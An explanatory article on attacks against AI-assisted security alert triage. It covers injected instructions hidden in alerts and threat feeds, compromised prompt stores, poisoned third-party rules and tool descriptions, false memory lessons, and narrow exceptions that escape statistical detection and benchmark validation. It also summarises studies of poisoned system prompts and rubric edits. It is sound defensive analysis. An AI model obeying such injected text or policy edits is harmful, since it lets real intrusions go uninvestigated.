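# Attacks on the prompts, policy rules and thresholds of AI-assisted security operations

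## How an AI system rates a security alert

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team and tools that monitor an organisation's computers, networks and user accounts and respond to attacks. Most of its work starts with an alert, a notice that some recorded activity fits a pattern associated with intrusion. Alert triage means deciding which alerts are real threats and which the team can close. Security teams now give part of that work to systems built on large language models. Such a system reads the alert, gathers evidence and returns a verdict, such as "malicious" or "false alarm". Some systems then close the alert themselves.

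The system's verdict depends on stored prompts, rules and exceptions written by the organisation or its suppliers, corrections saved from earlier cases, and the risk level at which a person must review the alert, as well as on the alert itself. Anyone who changes the prompts, rules, exceptions, corrections or review threshold, in an attack or by mistake, can make the system under-rate a real threat without changing any log entry or alert.

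SOCs hand triage to AI because they are short of analyst time. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) reports on fourteen months in the SOC of a large university, where two of the researchers worked regular shifts as analysts. Most alerts are benign, but an analyst still has to work through each one to establish that. Analysts spent much of a shift copying values from one browser tab to the next and waiting for the answer, and only a small fraction of the time judging the alerts. The researchers built an AI assistant to do the copying. It saved its heaviest users an estimated 30 to 50 per cent of the time per ticket, though the estimate relies on the analysts' own reports of how long manual work took.

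Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 SOC practitioners from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. The practitioners used to complain about false alarms that wasted their time. As they delegate more to language models, they worry more about false negatives, real threats that the model classifies as harmless and that people miss because they have come to rely on it. A majority rejected language models for core decisions such as detection and incident analysis. The practitioners were still very willing to adopt the technology, and said that competitive pressure left them few alternatives.

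### From sensor to verdict

Suppose a company's log-in service records one wrong password on each of four hundred accounts at three in the morning, then a successful sign-in to a payroll clerk's account from a hosting provider the clerk has never used. This looks like a successful password spray, in which an attacker tries a few common passwords across many accounts and gets into one. Written policy affects the case at seven points between the log entry and when the alert is closed or escalated.

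A *detection rule* turns the log entries into an alert when they meet a set condition, such as a certain number of failed log-ins across different accounts within an hour, followed by a success. If someone sets that number at five hundred, the four hundred failures produce no alert, and no later step can correct this. Some detection rules come from the SOC's own engineers and others from outside. Third-party rules are instructions, skills and detection content that outsiders write and an organisation loads into its tools.

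A *suppression rule* (Microsoft's term is "tuning rule") hides or automatically resolves alerts that fit a description. SOCs need such rules because a company's own vulnerability scanner may set off the same alarm every night. But an alert that a rule has resolved may never reach the AI system.

If the alert survives, software sends it to the model with a *system prompt*, the standing instructions used for every case. The prompt store is the database, file or cloud service that holds these instructions. In the university SOC, the system prompt set out the workflow, the order in which the assistant tried its tools, the conditions for abandoning a line of inquiry and the layout of the report. If those conditions let the model stop once the sign-in address turns out to have a clean reputation, it will not reach the four hundred earlier failures in the payroll clerk's case.

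*Organisation-specific instructions* add local facts and priorities, and the university study shows why a SOC wants them. The assistant returned "uncertain" on 40 of the 108 tickets that Banstola and colleagues analysed, and analysts closed 26 of those as benign. Fifteen of the 26 involved a connection to a Cloudflare tunnel, a service that makes a program on a private machine reachable from the internet. Such tunnels are ordinary on a campus where students run their own devices. The analysts knew this, but none of the assistant's data sources included it. The obvious remedy is to add a sentence to the instructions saying so. That sentence will also cover an intruder who uses a tunnel to keep access to the network, unless its author limits it to, say, the student residences. A rule that lowers the rating only for certain users, hosts or event types is called a scoped exception.

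Commercial products accept similar text. The triage agents in Purview, Microsoft's data-protection suite, take "custom instructions". Microsoft's product roadmap gives the example of an instruction to focus on alerts about financial information for one named user over the last 20 days.

*Remembered feedback* can change ratings without anyone editing the instructions. Microsoft's *Deploy and Configure DLP Alert Triage Agent* describes an agent that rates possible leaks of confidential data. When an analyst moves an alert from "Needs Attention" to "Less Urgent", the agent takes the correction into account in later decisions about the same user and policy. If an analyst once marked the payroll clerk's odd sign-ins as harmless because the clerk was travelling, a system with this kind of memory could apply that correction on the night of the attack.

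The last two points are the *escalation threshold*, the estimated risk above which an alert goes to a person, and the *closing rule*, which sets the action that follows the verdict. Raising the threshold closes more alerts. In the university SOC, a person closed every ticket, and the assistant's tools could read the SOC's systems but not alter them, so the only harm from a faulty run was a wasted investigation. A closing rule that acts directly on the verdict removes that protection.

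A policy rule is any written instruction or setting for how the system should rate a kind of event, wherever it appears in this sequence. A lowered rating is one below what the event would have received under the approved policy. This definition does not depend on what the event really was, so an approved policy that is too lax can produce false negatives without any lowered rating.

### Microsoft's Security Alert Triage Agent

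Microsoft has documented one such commercial system in detail, the Security Alert Triage Agent in Microsoft Defender, its suite for detecting and responding to attacks. The agent began as the Phishing Triage Agent, which Microsoft listed as generally available in its December 2025 product news. Around the RSA Conference, an annual security industry event, Microsoft extended it to identity and cloud alerts; by the company's own figure, the phishing version identifies 6.5 times more malicious alerts than analysts working alone (Microsoft, 2026).

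Microsoft's documentation in May 2026 listed one type of email alert (a user reports a message as malware or phishing), more than fifty cloud alerts and three identity alerts. The email part was generally available, and the rest was in preview. The identity alerts were a password spray, an inbox rule like those fraudsters set up in hijacked business mailboxes, and an account compromised after a password spray. The payroll clerk's case is of the third type.

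The agent starts when Defender creates a matching alert. It assigns the alert to itself, tags the alert's incident, examines the evidence and records a verdict with an explanation. According to Microsoft's earlier documentation of the phishing version, the agent can analyse an email's text, open files and links in a safe environment, read screenshots, look up threat intelligence and search the organisation's other security data.

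The agent classifies alerts it judges to be false alarms as False Positives and resolves them. It classifies alerts it judges to be malicious as True Positives and leaves the incidents open for an analyst to investigate. An analyst who investigates an incident wrongly marked malicious will therefore find the mistake. But a real attack wrongly marked as a false alarm is no longer in the list of open work, so it will be found only if someone reviews resolved alerts. The tag and stored explanation help with that review.

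The agent does not triage alerts that a tuning rule has already resolved. Setting up the agent turns off the built-in tuning rules for the alert types it supports, but Microsoft tells customers to disable any custom rules that resolve the same alerts. If a customer forgot to disable a custom rule for password sprays, that rule would close the payroll clerk's alert and the agent would never examine it.

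### How a comment becomes a lesson

In May 2026 the agent's memory worked only for email alerts, so the payroll clerk example doesn't apply here. Suppose instead that an employee reports a message from the company's real benefits provider, and the agent marks it as phishing. An analyst who knows the message is legitimate changes the classification and types a reason into a free-text field. If the analyst then saves without doing anything else, Defender keeps the comment for audit, but the agent doesn't use it.

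The analyst can also select an option to teach the agent and request an evaluation. The agent then turns the analyst's comment into a "lesson", a guideline for similar messages, and displays it so the analyst can check that it matches what they meant. The evaluation includes what Microsoft describes as basic safety checks on whether the comment is relevant and whether it conflicts with earlier feedback on similar email. When the analyst saves the lesson, the agent stores it in memory and applies it to matching messages as supporting evidence, so it influences later verdicts without determining them. An analyst can give feedback only once per alert and must choose either phishing or not malicious to teach the agent.

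Neither check establishes that the comment is true. The conflict check also favours whichever lesson was taught first. A mistaken lesson passes it if no earlier lesson contradicts it, and a second analyst who later tries to teach the agent the correct lesson gets an error message. That analyst can reword the comment or have the earlier lesson rejected.

Anyone with at least the agent's own permissions can teach it a lesson, but rejecting one requires a more privileged role, Security Administrator in Entra, Microsoft's identity service. For email, teaching requires permission to read security data and message content and to manage alerts, which an analyst who handles phishing reports would need anyway. In the documented procedure, one analyst can write the comment, approve the preview and save the lesson without involving anyone else.

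A feedback page records each comment, the lesson drawn from it, its author and date, the original and changed classifications, and a status (in use, not in use, or conflict). Administrators have to manage the entries one at a time. Removing the agent deletes all its feedback but keeps the history of the incidents it has triaged.

### Thresholds made of words

Much conventional triage software gives each alert a numerical score s(x, p), where x is the alert and p is the policy in force. The software sends the alert to a person when s(x, p) > t, where t is the escalation threshold. If someone raises t from 70 to 85, the change is visible in the settings, and an engineer can count how many of last month's alerts scored between the two values.

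A language model can return verdicts without any threshold t. Microsoft's documentation gives no numerical threshold for the Security Alert Triage Agent, and its guide to the data-leak agent presents custom instructions and multiple risk factors as an improvement on static severity thresholds. Without t, the cut-off depends on how the instructions are worded. An instruction to close alerts when the activity "appears" routine could close the payroll clerk's sign-in, while an instruction to close them when the evidence "establishes" that it is routine could leave it open. Measuring the effect of such a change requires running the same alerts under both versions and comparing the verdicts. The same problem arises when the model returns a score, because the wording of p also affects s, which can fall while t stays at 70.

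The university tickets include an example of an unwritten threshold. On seven of them, the assistant's draft verdict was malicious but the analyst closed the ticket as benign. Banstola and colleagues found that the assistant was clearly wrong on one. Either verdict was defensible on the other six, five of which depended on how much an internet address's clean reputation should count against a signature that marks its traffic as malicious. A sentence about this in the system prompt would have worked as a threshold setting, though it would have been hard to recognise as one.

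Loosely worded feedback can lead an AI system to rate too many messages as malicious, or too few. Microsoft's examples of bad feedback include a comment that mass internal emails with attachments are phishing, which may lead to too many malicious verdicts. Another example treats any message whose subject line has a positive sentiment as legitimate, a condition an attacker can easily meet.

### One policy, many alerts

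An error in a shared policy affects every matching alert in the same direction, so the resulting mistakes do not average out. Running the model again adds little as a check because the second run starts from the same instructions. By contrast, if an analyst misjudges the payroll clerk's alert at the end of a long shift, a colleague may well get the next such alert right. In the university SOC, analysts could keep several named prompts of their own, but anyone who had not written one used a shared default. The researchers revised that default during the deployment. They changed only the layout of the report, but a change to the stopping conditions would have reached the same people in the same way.

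A supplier can make such a change for all its customers at once. In November 2025 Microsoft (2025) announced that its agent for insider-risk alerts, which concern employees who may be misusing data, would stop accepting new custom instructions and stop following existing ones. It planned to restore the feature in 2026. No attacker was involved, but a customer who relied on an instruction to put certain alerts first would have lost that priority without editing anything. According to the same notice, analysts' feedback went to Microsoft and not into the agent's memory. Microsoft's guide to the agent, *Deploy and Configure IRM Alert Triage Agent*, describes feedback that does carry over into later decisions. The effect of reclassifying an alert therefore depends on the version a customer is running.

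The more alerts a system handles, the more a single faulty rule can affect, and coverage has grown quickly. On 17 November 2026 Microsoft (2026) announced the general availability of Microsoft Perception, a platform of cooperating security agents. Microsoft says the platform's Triage Agent can handle about 80 per cent of the alerts in a typical Defender queue. The agent can start automatically on a trigger, and it accepts alerts from some other vendors' products. In *Microsoft Takes Perception Agentic Security Platform Out of Preview*, Kovacs (2026) reports that four of the platform's defensive agents are generally available. Microsoft documented the lesson procedure described above in May for the Defender agent, and Perception may handle feedback differently. Microsoft's *Ignite 2026* (2026) lists two preview features for the surrounding platform, audit logs for automation and "detections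 as code", which usually means keeping detection rules as files with a version history.

An attacker can also try to influence a verdict through the alert itself. Alert-content injection means hiding instructions in the logs, emails or files that the AI system has to assess, so that the model follows them instead of treating them as evidence. The attacker needs no access to the SOC's settings, only a way to get content into the evidence. In its basic form, the attack affects the alerts that carry the hidden text, and an investigator can find the text there afterwards. Thurner and colleagues left attack techniques out of the list of risks they put to practitioners, but the practitioners repeatedly raised prompt injection themselves.

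Changing the policy itself requires write access to a prompt store, a rule or a memory, or a mistake by someone who has that access. Once the change is in place, the attacker's activity needs no special content, and an investigator who examines the alert will find nothing wrong with it. If the system has a memory, malicious content can also change the policy. For example, if hidden text in one email misleads an analyst or an agent into saving a lesson, that lesson affects every later message that matches it.

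## Threat models and the arithmetic of a lowered rating

A threat model sets out who might attack a system, what access they need and what they can do with it. *Architecting the Secure AI-SOC* (Gazani, Kounoupidis and colleagues, 2026) gives one for alert-content injection. The attacker cannot reach the SOC's log-analysis software or the keys to its language model, but plants text where the SOC will read it, for instance in the part of a web request that names the visitor's browser. The paper treats the SOC's instructions to the language model as trusted, and its defences inspect the alerts the language model receives and the answers it gives.

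Those defences help much less when the instructions themselves are wrong. One of them makes the model confirm that its answer contains an action from an approved list, which includes "none". If someone has rewritten the policy so that the model recommends no action against an intruder, the answer is well formed and passes the check.

*Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) splits every attack path into preconditions, execution and impact, and treats the order of the steps as part of the attack. The paper develops this method on a healthcare assistant and proposes it for other critical systems. In a SOC, the precondition is write access to something that affects the verdict, the execution is an edit to it, and the impact is an intrusion that nobody investigates. The edit does no harm without an intrusion that it covers, so an attacker has to carry out both, with the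 edit in place before the system rates the alert. An administrator can also make the edit by accident, and an attacker who doesn't know about it may then benefit.

### Three routes to the policy

| Route | Who makes the change | Access needed | What changes | How long it lasts | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compromised prompt storage | An outsider with stolen access, or an insider | Write access to the prompt store or the system's memory | Instructions, saved lessons, thresholds | Until someone restores an approved version | The store's change history, if it survives |
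| Tampered third-party rules | A supplier, or someone who controls the supplier's account | Write access to the supplier's files, none to the SOC | Detection content, skills, tool descriptions | Until each customer replaces its copy | An ordinary-looking update |
| Misconfigured internal policy | A careless administrator | Permissions that come with the job | Thresholds, tuning rules, exceptions | Until someone reviews the setting | A full record of an authorised change |

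The hard part of attacking prompt storage is getting write access, and the ways to get it are familiar from ordinary intrusions. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025) reviews 198 works on attacks and defences and notes that systems built on language models inherit the threats of common software and add their own. *ATLAS* (2026), a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems maintained by the US non-profit MITRE, gives specific examples. Stolen credentials may give an attacker write access to AI components in production. A stolen session cookie, the token a browser keeps after log-in, may let a thief change an agent's configuration without a password. It may also bypass multi-factor authentication, because the real user has already completed it.

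Some changes don't require an administrator's account. In Microsoft's email triage, as documented in May 2026, an attacker who stole an analyst's account could add a lesson that the analyst had no permission to reject.

According to MITRE's *Modify AI Agent Configuration*, a changed configuration persists beyond any single agent and affects every agent that shares it, so restarting the agent doesn't undo the change. The evidence is in the configuration store's change history. But *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) describes attackers who include an insider or operator with privileged access to prompts, logs and deployment settings. Such a person might abuse the logs or prevent a rollback, in which case both the change history and the earlier configuration could be missing when an investigator needs them.

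An attacker who tampers with third-party rules doesn't need access to the SOC, because the SOC's own software fetches the altered file. In one version of this attack, which MITRE calls a rug pull, a publisher offers a sound component, waits for people to adopt it and then issues a harmful update. Buyers tend to examine a component most closely when they first choose it, so the later update tends to get less scrutiny.

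The tampered text need not be about alerts. A language model may receive the descriptions of all its connected tools together, and a harmful description of one tool can change how the model uses another, even if the model never calls the first. For example, a harmful description of a skill for formatting reports could affect how the model looks up a sign-in address. MITRE adds that the model may receive more of a description than the engineer sees on the screen.

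When a supplier withdraws a bad version, the copies already installed stay as they are. Each customer's log shows an update from a trusted supplier, and someone has to compare the new file with the old one to find the tampering. But many customers receive the same file, so one customer who compares the versions can warn the rest.

Threat feeds, the lists of hostile addresses and files that SOCs buy or share, are a borderline case. Gazani and colleagues describe an attacker who submits an address to a public feed with instructions hidden in its description. The instructions have no effect until an alert causes the SOC to look up the address. MITRE distinguishes a poisoned tool from a sound tool that correctly retrieves poisoned data. Under that distinction, the feed is a long-lasting form of alert-content injection. The feed would become a third-party rule if the SOC loaded its text as instructions.

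Internal policy can be misconfigured without a break-in. For example, an engineer might raise a threshold to clear a backlog, or write a tuning rule for the vulnerability scanner that also matches other machines on the same network. This route leaves the best record of any, with a real name, a date and perhaps an approved change ticket. But that record is also the least useful as a warning, because it looks like every other authorised change. Nobody has a reason to look for it, since there is no intruder to evict and no supplier to announce a fault.

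Any of these routes can lead to a global change that affects the rating of every alert, such as a higher escalation threshold for the whole SOC. The result can also be a scoped exception, such as an instruction to treat the payroll clerk's foreign sign-ins as business travel.

Natanzi and Tang define a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit or trigger by accident, and keep the word "attack" for deliberate acts. A disloyal administrator who writes the travel exception to help an accomplice leaves the same record as a careless one who writes it because the clerk asked, and the model closes the same alerts in both cases. Intent still matters, because an attacker can choose which alerts the exception covers.

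### Where the current classifications put these changes

The closest match is in ATLAS, whose July 2026 release has an entry for modifying an AI agent's configuration, explicitly including the system prompt. Another entry, on poisoning an agent's context, fits false lessons in a triage system's memory. The entries for the rug pull and for poisoning agent tools, a category that includes skills, fit third-party rules. Alert-content injection belongs under prompt injection, where Gazani and colleagues also put it.

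MITRE rates each technique's maturity on a scale set out in its *Updates* (2025). "Feasible" means that a technique has worked in research, "demonstrated" that someone has shown it on a realistic system, and "realized" that a real attacker has used it. MITRE rates the use of stolen accounts "realized" but changing an agent's configuration only "demonstrated". On the supplier route, it rates the rug pull "realized" and poisoning a tool's description or instructions "demonstrated". So on both routes MITRE has evidence that real attackers have got in, but only demonstrations of the step that rewrites what the model reads.

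This is easy to miss because the parent entry for tool poisoning is rated "realized". Of its three subdivisions, only the one for hidden program code has that rating, and the incident MITRE cites there is a tampered email tool that stole its users' messages. Such code works whether or not a language model follows any instructions. Tampered triage rules are text, so the lower rating applies to them.

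The examples in the configuration entry are redirected outputs, leaked data and weakened controls on the agent itself, and they don't include a lowered alert rating either. The definition is broad enough to cover a triage agent that someone has told to be lenient, but a SOC reading the entry will have to infer that. MITRE's companion catalogue of defences, D3FEND, had nothing mapped to the technique and invited contributions.

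MITRE's older catalogue, ATT&CK, covers attacks on ordinary computers and networks. Version 19 split its "Defense Evasion" category into "Stealth" and "Defense Impairment", according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for April. The distinction is useful here because activity that blends in with normal traffic is stealth, whereas an attacker who rewrites the triage policy is impairing the defence. ATLAS still had the single category in its July release. Version 20 of ATT&CK, current since 13 October according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for October, adds techniques that concern AI.

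The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) publishes a ranked list of risks for applications built on language models. OWASP (2026) says the current edition, dated 3 August 2026, draws on thousands of real incidents. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists prompt injection first, followed by leaks of sensitive information and excessive agency. Supply chain risks are fourth, data and model poisoning fifth, and hidden context exposure eighth. The other four are runaway use of resources, false output, flaws in the searchable stores from which a model retrieves text, and failure to check a model's output before other software uses it.

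In OWASP's list, third-party rules go under supply chain risks. A compromised prompt store is harder to place, because "hidden context exposure" covers outsiders reading the hidden instructions, whereas here they write them. False lessons in a memory could go under data poisoning. Excessive agency, which here means that the system may close alerts without a person involved, makes every attack route worse. Along with the list, OWASP (2026) announced an Agent Control Standard for securing AI agents.

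NIST, the US standards agency, has a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, AI 100-2e2025. Natanzi and Tang cross-checked their own taxonomy against it, ATLAS and OWASP's list. For generative AI, NIST sorts attacks by the attacker's aim, such as stopping the service, corrupting its output or extracting private data. A lowered rating is corrupted output, which NIST calls an integrity violation. Supply-chain attacks have a separate class.

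None of these has an obvious category for the careless administrator. ATLAS and the NIST taxonomy describe adversaries, and none of OWASP's ten headings covers an authorised person who writes a bad policy. Natanzi and Tang come closest, listing "unsafe policy changes" among the typical acts of an insider or operator, but they do so in a table of attackers. Moia and colleagues cite a general database of AI risks that does record whether a harm was intentional. A SOC that counts incidents by ATLAS or OWASP label will probably count its own mistakes separately or not at all.

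### When an alert is worth escalating

How much a lowered rating matters depends on what mistakes cost. Let p now stand for the probability that an alert is a real attack, given the evidence. Let C_FP be the cost of a needless escalation, mostly an analyst's time, and C_FN the cost of a missed attack. If the SOC closes the alert, its expected loss is p × C_FN. If it escalates, its expected loss is (1 − p) × C_FP, because the escalation was needless only if the alert was benign. Escalating is the cheaper choice, or equally cheap, when

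(1 − p) × C_FP ≤ p × C_FN,

which rearranges to

p ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

The right-hand side is the escalation threshold t. In *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026) take this rule from the general theory of cost-sensitive classification and apply it to the choice between escalating and closing an alert. The derivation assumes that correct decisions cost nothing and that p is calibrated, meaning that about one in twenty of the alerts the system rates at 5 per cent really is an attack.

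The threshold t depends only on the ratio of the two costs. If a missed attack costs 99 times as much as a needless escalation, t is 1/(1 + 99), or 0.01. If it costs 9 times as much, t is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.10. A policy with an instruction to the system to save analysts' time unless there is real cause for concern may imply a ratio of 9 without containing any number, and its author may never have considered the cost of a missed attack.

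Suppose a needless escalation costs 1 and a missed attack costs 99, but the system behaves as though a missed attack cost only 9. It will close every alert whose probability of being an attack, p, is between 0.01 and 0.10. Each of these closures raises the SOC's expected loss by 99p − (1 − p), or 100p − 1. The increase is 0 at p = 0.01, 4 at p = 0.05, and almost 9 just below p = 0.10. Closing 200 alerts at p = 0.05 would avoid 190 needless escalations and miss 10 attacks, for a net loss of 990 − 190 = 800. Each closure would still look reasonable on its own, because the alert was 95 per cent likely to be harmless.

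An attacker can get the same result without changing the threshold by making the model interpret the evidence more leniently. The odds of attack are 1 to 99 at p = 0.01 and 1 to 9 at p = 0.10, which is eleven times as high. An instruction that leads the model to divide the odds on every alert by eleven closes exactly the alerts that raising the threshold from 0.01 to 0.10 would have closed. For example, an alert at p = 0.05 drops to about 0.005, below the unchanged threshold of 0.01.

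A higher threshold makes a SOC miss the attacks that score between the old value and the new one. Chowdhury and Tanvir provide figures for this. They treated each record in UNSW-NB15, a public collection of labelled network traffic, as an alert, and scored the records with two conventional classifiers, a logistic regression and a random forest. They then simulated an analyst who escalates alerts at different score thresholds.

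With the logistic regression, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 increased missed attacks from 23,693 to 32,490 and cut false alarms from 12,959 to 9,285. With the random forest, the same change added only 109 missed attacks to the existing 27,400 and removed 4,353 false alarms. Under the paper's weights of 1 for a false alarm and 10 for a missed attack, the random forest's total loss fell slightly. The paper's general claim that the stricter threshold substantially increases missed attacks therefore holds only for the logistic regression.

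Lowering the threshold had a far larger effect. At costs of 1 and 10, the rule gives t = 0.0909. With that threshold, missed attacks fell to 2,286 for the logistic regression and 77 for the random forest, while false alarms rose to 20,396 and 18,007. Part of the improvement may come from calibration, which Chowdhury and Tanvir introduced at the same time. The safety override they added for uncertain alerts, those with probabilities between 0.45 and 0.55, cannot have contributed because the new threshold already escalates all of them. No analyst took part and neither classifier is a language model, but the results show that the same change of threshold can be almost harmless with one set of scores and harmful with another, which is a reason to replay past alerts before accepting a change.

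### Ten thousand alerts a day

A SOC sees how many alerts reach its analysts, but not p or the attacks it misses. To see how much that count reveals, suppose a SOC receives 10,000 alerts a day, of which 100 are malicious. Under the approved policy, the AI system escalates 95 of the malicious alerts and 5 per cent of the 9,900 benign ones.

Suppose someone makes a global change, after which the system escalates 70 of the malicious alerts and 2 per cent of the benign ones. Or suppose someone leaves the general policy alone and adds a scoped exception that closes every alert from the payroll clerk's account, which an intruder is using. The account produces 40 alerts a day, 5 of them malicious. If the system would otherwise have escalated these alerts at the usual rates, the exception removes an average of 4.75 malicious and 1.75 benign escalations a day.

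| Policy | Malicious alerts escalated | Benign alerts escalated | Total escalated | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 95 | 495 | 590 | 5 |
| Global change | 70 | 198 | 268 | 30 |
| Scoped exception | 90.25 | 493.25 | 583.5 | 9.75 |

The global change cuts the analysts' queue by 322 a day, or 55 per cent. If daily counts follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for independent events, their standard deviation is the square root of the mean, about 24 for a mean of 590. The fall is more than thirteen standard deviations, which is too large to be normal daily variation.

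Analysts who have complained for years about false alarms may not object to the change, because the share of escalated alerts that are real attacks rises from 16 to 26 per cent. If a needless escalation costs 1 and a missed attack costs 99, however, the daily loss rises from 990 to 3,168. If a missed attack costs only 9, the loss falls from 540 to 468, and a manager who accepts that figure would be right to welcome the change. The two policies break even when a missed attack costs 297/25, or roughly 12, times as much as a needless escalation. A SOC can easily see that escalations have fallen, but to judge the change it needs an estimate of these costs, which many SOCs may never have written down.

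The scoped exception lowers the count by six or seven, about a quarter of one standard deviation. Even a SOC that knew its old average exactly would need about 56 days of counts before a fall that small reached two standard deviations of the new average. Detecting the fall would be harder with real counts, which vary more than the Poisson model allows because they rise and fall with the working week and a single noisy incident can set off dozens of alerts.

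The exception is also much more useful to an attacker for its size. Nearly three-quarters of the escalations it removes are real attacks, compared with about one in thirteen for the global change. An edit this narrow may pass a validation test if it affects none of the test cases, and known-answer alerts would expose it only if some of them imitated activity on that account.

Counting escalations for each account separately would reveal the exception quickly only if the intruder was active before it was added. The clerk's account would then go from 6.5 escalations a day to none, and under the Poisson model a day with none would otherwise happen about once in 670 days. A careful attacker adds the exception first. If the account's normal traffic is its 35 benign alerts a day, the system used to escalate 1.75 of them on average and none on about one day in six. One day without escalations is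 therefore unremarkable, though a whole week would be unusual. For an account with only a handful of alerts a day, even a week without escalations would be normal.

The example also shows roughly how much more harm a malicious exception does than a careless one. Suppose a careless administrator writes the same exception for accounts that together produce 40 alerts a day and are no more likely than others to be under attack. At the SOC's average rate, 0.4 of those alerts are malicious, and the exception causes 0.38 additional missed attacks a day. The attacker's exception causes 4.75, more than twelve times as many, because the attacker knows which account the intrusion will use. The careless exception becomes just as harmful if an intruder takes over one of the covered accounts by chance, or learns of the exception and looks for those accounts.

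A careful administrator should still aim for narrow rules, as with the university's Cloudflare tunnels. But a mistake in a narrow rule barely changes the daily count, so the SOC has to find it by reading the rule.

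## Experiments that alter instructions, criteria and learned policies

The figures for a SOC with 10,000 alerts a day assume that the AI system applies an altered rule as soon as someone stores it. That depends on how closely models follow written rules, which a study of office assistants measured. In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, Wu and Gong (2026) gave five models the same 120 tasks, once without the organisation's rules in the system prompt and once with them.

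The tasks involved email and file sharing. In half of them, an assistant that simply did what the user asked would break the organisation's policy. For example, a user asks the assistant to share everything in an onboarding folder with a new engineer. One of the three files, "Team Reference Sheet", is a staffing document that only managers and human resources may see. The assistant's tools show the file's name but not the restriction.

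Two of the models came from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5.4, its smaller nano version and GPT-5 mini). Human reviewers labelled all 1,200 runs. The models broke policy in 286 of 300 risky runs (95.3 per cent) without the rules and in 122 of 300 (40.7 per cent) with them. For four of the models, the rules cut violations from 54–59 out of 60 runs to 15–19, but for GPT-5.4 nano they fell only from 59 to 51.

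Judging by the same comparison, deleting the rules would bring back 37 to 40 violations per 60 risky tasks for each of the four models that followed them, but only eight for GPT-5.4 nano. So a model that follows written policy closely is more useful to a SOC, but someone who changes the policy can also do more damage.

The rules called for caution, so the experiment doesn't show how the models would respond to a rule that called for leniency. The system prompt also instructed the assistants to be proactive and avoid unnecessary questions, which Wu and Gong think probably raised the number of violations.

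Even with the rules in the prompt, the models lacked the facts they needed to apply them, such as who may see a given file. Wu and Gong therefore built Sentinel, a separate checker that looks up people and documents in a record of the organisation before an action goes ahead. Its decisions matched the human labels in 93 per cent of runs. In a further test, Sentinel caught every violation when the record was complete. When they deleted a tenth of the entries at random, it caught 86.8 per cent of violations on average, and with half missing it caught 51.6 per cent. Blanking only the field for how far inside the organisation a person or document belongs cut detection to 40 per cent.

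The random deletions never caused a false alarm, so users would have had no reason to complain as the checker lost its ability to detect problems. In a SOC, the corresponding records might be lists of trusted machines or travelling staff. Someone who can edit such a list can lower ratings without changing the policy's wording.

### Poisoned system prompts

Wu and Gong's assistants had honest instructions, whereas Guo and Cai (2025) studied assistants whose instructions had been altered, in *System Prompt Poisoning*. Most earlier work on attacks had dealt with hostile user messages or with ways of extracting information from a model's output. An altered system prompt persists from one conversation to the next, so it affects users who have sent nothing unusual. The paper predates the current models, but the weakness may well remain, because a model that obeys its system prompt has no obvious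 way to distinguish an approved prompt from an altered one.

Pham and Le (2026), in *PARASITE*, study a third-party attack through system prompts that people download from public marketplaces. Their method rewrites a prompt so that the model gives compromised answers to chosen queries, such as whom to vote for as US president, but remains useful for everything else. On the targeted queries, the models' F1 score, which combines precision and completeness, fell by up to 70 per cent, with minimal loss of general ability. The altered prompts also got past automatic typo correction and filters that look for improbable text, because real system prompts already contain plenty of irregular wording.

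The commercial models in that study were GPT-4o mini and GPT-3.5, so its numbers are a poor guide to how much a current model's performance would drop. But the attack follows the same pattern as a malicious scoped exception. A customer who tested the downloaded prompt on a range of ordinary cases would find that it worked.

### Marking criteria that pass their test

A customer might answer that it would test the new prompt against a benchmark with known answers. In *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026) examined how much protection such a test gives. They studied language-model judges, which read two responses to a question and pick the better one according to a rubric, a written set of marking criteria. Developers usually check a rubric by comparing the judge's choices with human choices on a benchmark, then use the judge on other material for which they have no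 human choices. A SOC does something similar when it replays a revised policy on a sample of past alerts and then applies it to everything.

Let R be the original rubric and R′ the edited one. Let B(R) be the share of benchmark pairs on which the judge, using R, agrees with the reference labels, and let T(R) be the same share in the target domain, where the developers will use the judge. Ding and colleagues say that *rubric-induced preference drift* has occurred when two conditions hold:

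T(R′) < T(R) − τ

B(R′) ≥ B(R) − ε

Here τ is the amount by which agreement on the target must fall, and ε is the small loss on the benchmark that the developers will tolerate. The edit therefore passes validation but makes the judge worse on the target.

The editor in this threat model can rewrite only the rubric, while the model, questions and responses stay fixed. An attacker with write access to a prompt store would have the same power, and security researchers have found writable prompts at the consultancy McKinsey. The editor also needs labelled samples from both domains. The experiments used 2,000 pairs from each, with another 1,000 held back for the final test. An outsider would struggle to collect that many labelled alerts from a SOC, but an insider, or an intruder who could read the case history, might already have access to them.

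Ding and colleagues ran an automated search for damaging edits to the rubric. One model, DeepSeek-V3, proposed new versions, and another, Qwen3-14B, judged the samples under each. The search kept the versions that still performed well on the benchmark and agreed least with the reference labels on the target domain. The researchers instructed DeepSeek-V3 to fix the judge's mistakes without telling it the purpose of the search. On the target domain, the supposed mistakes were correct decisions with their labels reversed. An honest engineer who revises a triage policy to fix a list of mislabelled cases would be in much the same position.

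The search covered two target domains for helpfulness and two for harmlessness. RMB and SafeRLHF are collections of response pairs with human preferences. The figures below are the Qwen3-14B judge's accuracy on the held-back pairs before and after the edit.

| Target domain | Benchmark accuracy | Target accuracy | Loss on target (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, real-world requests | 72.8% → 73.2% | 61.9% → 52.4% | 9.5 |
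| Helpfulness, creative writing | 72.8% → 72.1% | 59.1% → 54.5% | 4.6 |
| Harmlessness, RMB | 68.6% → 70.6% | 82.6% → 54.7% | 27.9 |
| Harmlessness, SafeRLHF | 67.4% → 69.1% | 69.8% → 62.7% | 7.1 |

The judge chooses between two responses, so random guessing would score about 50 per cent. On RMB, the judge was right more than 80 per cent of the time before the edit. The edit lowered its accuracy most of the way to 50 per cent, while its benchmark score rose by two points. The only fall on a benchmark, 0.7 points, is small enough to be sampling noise.

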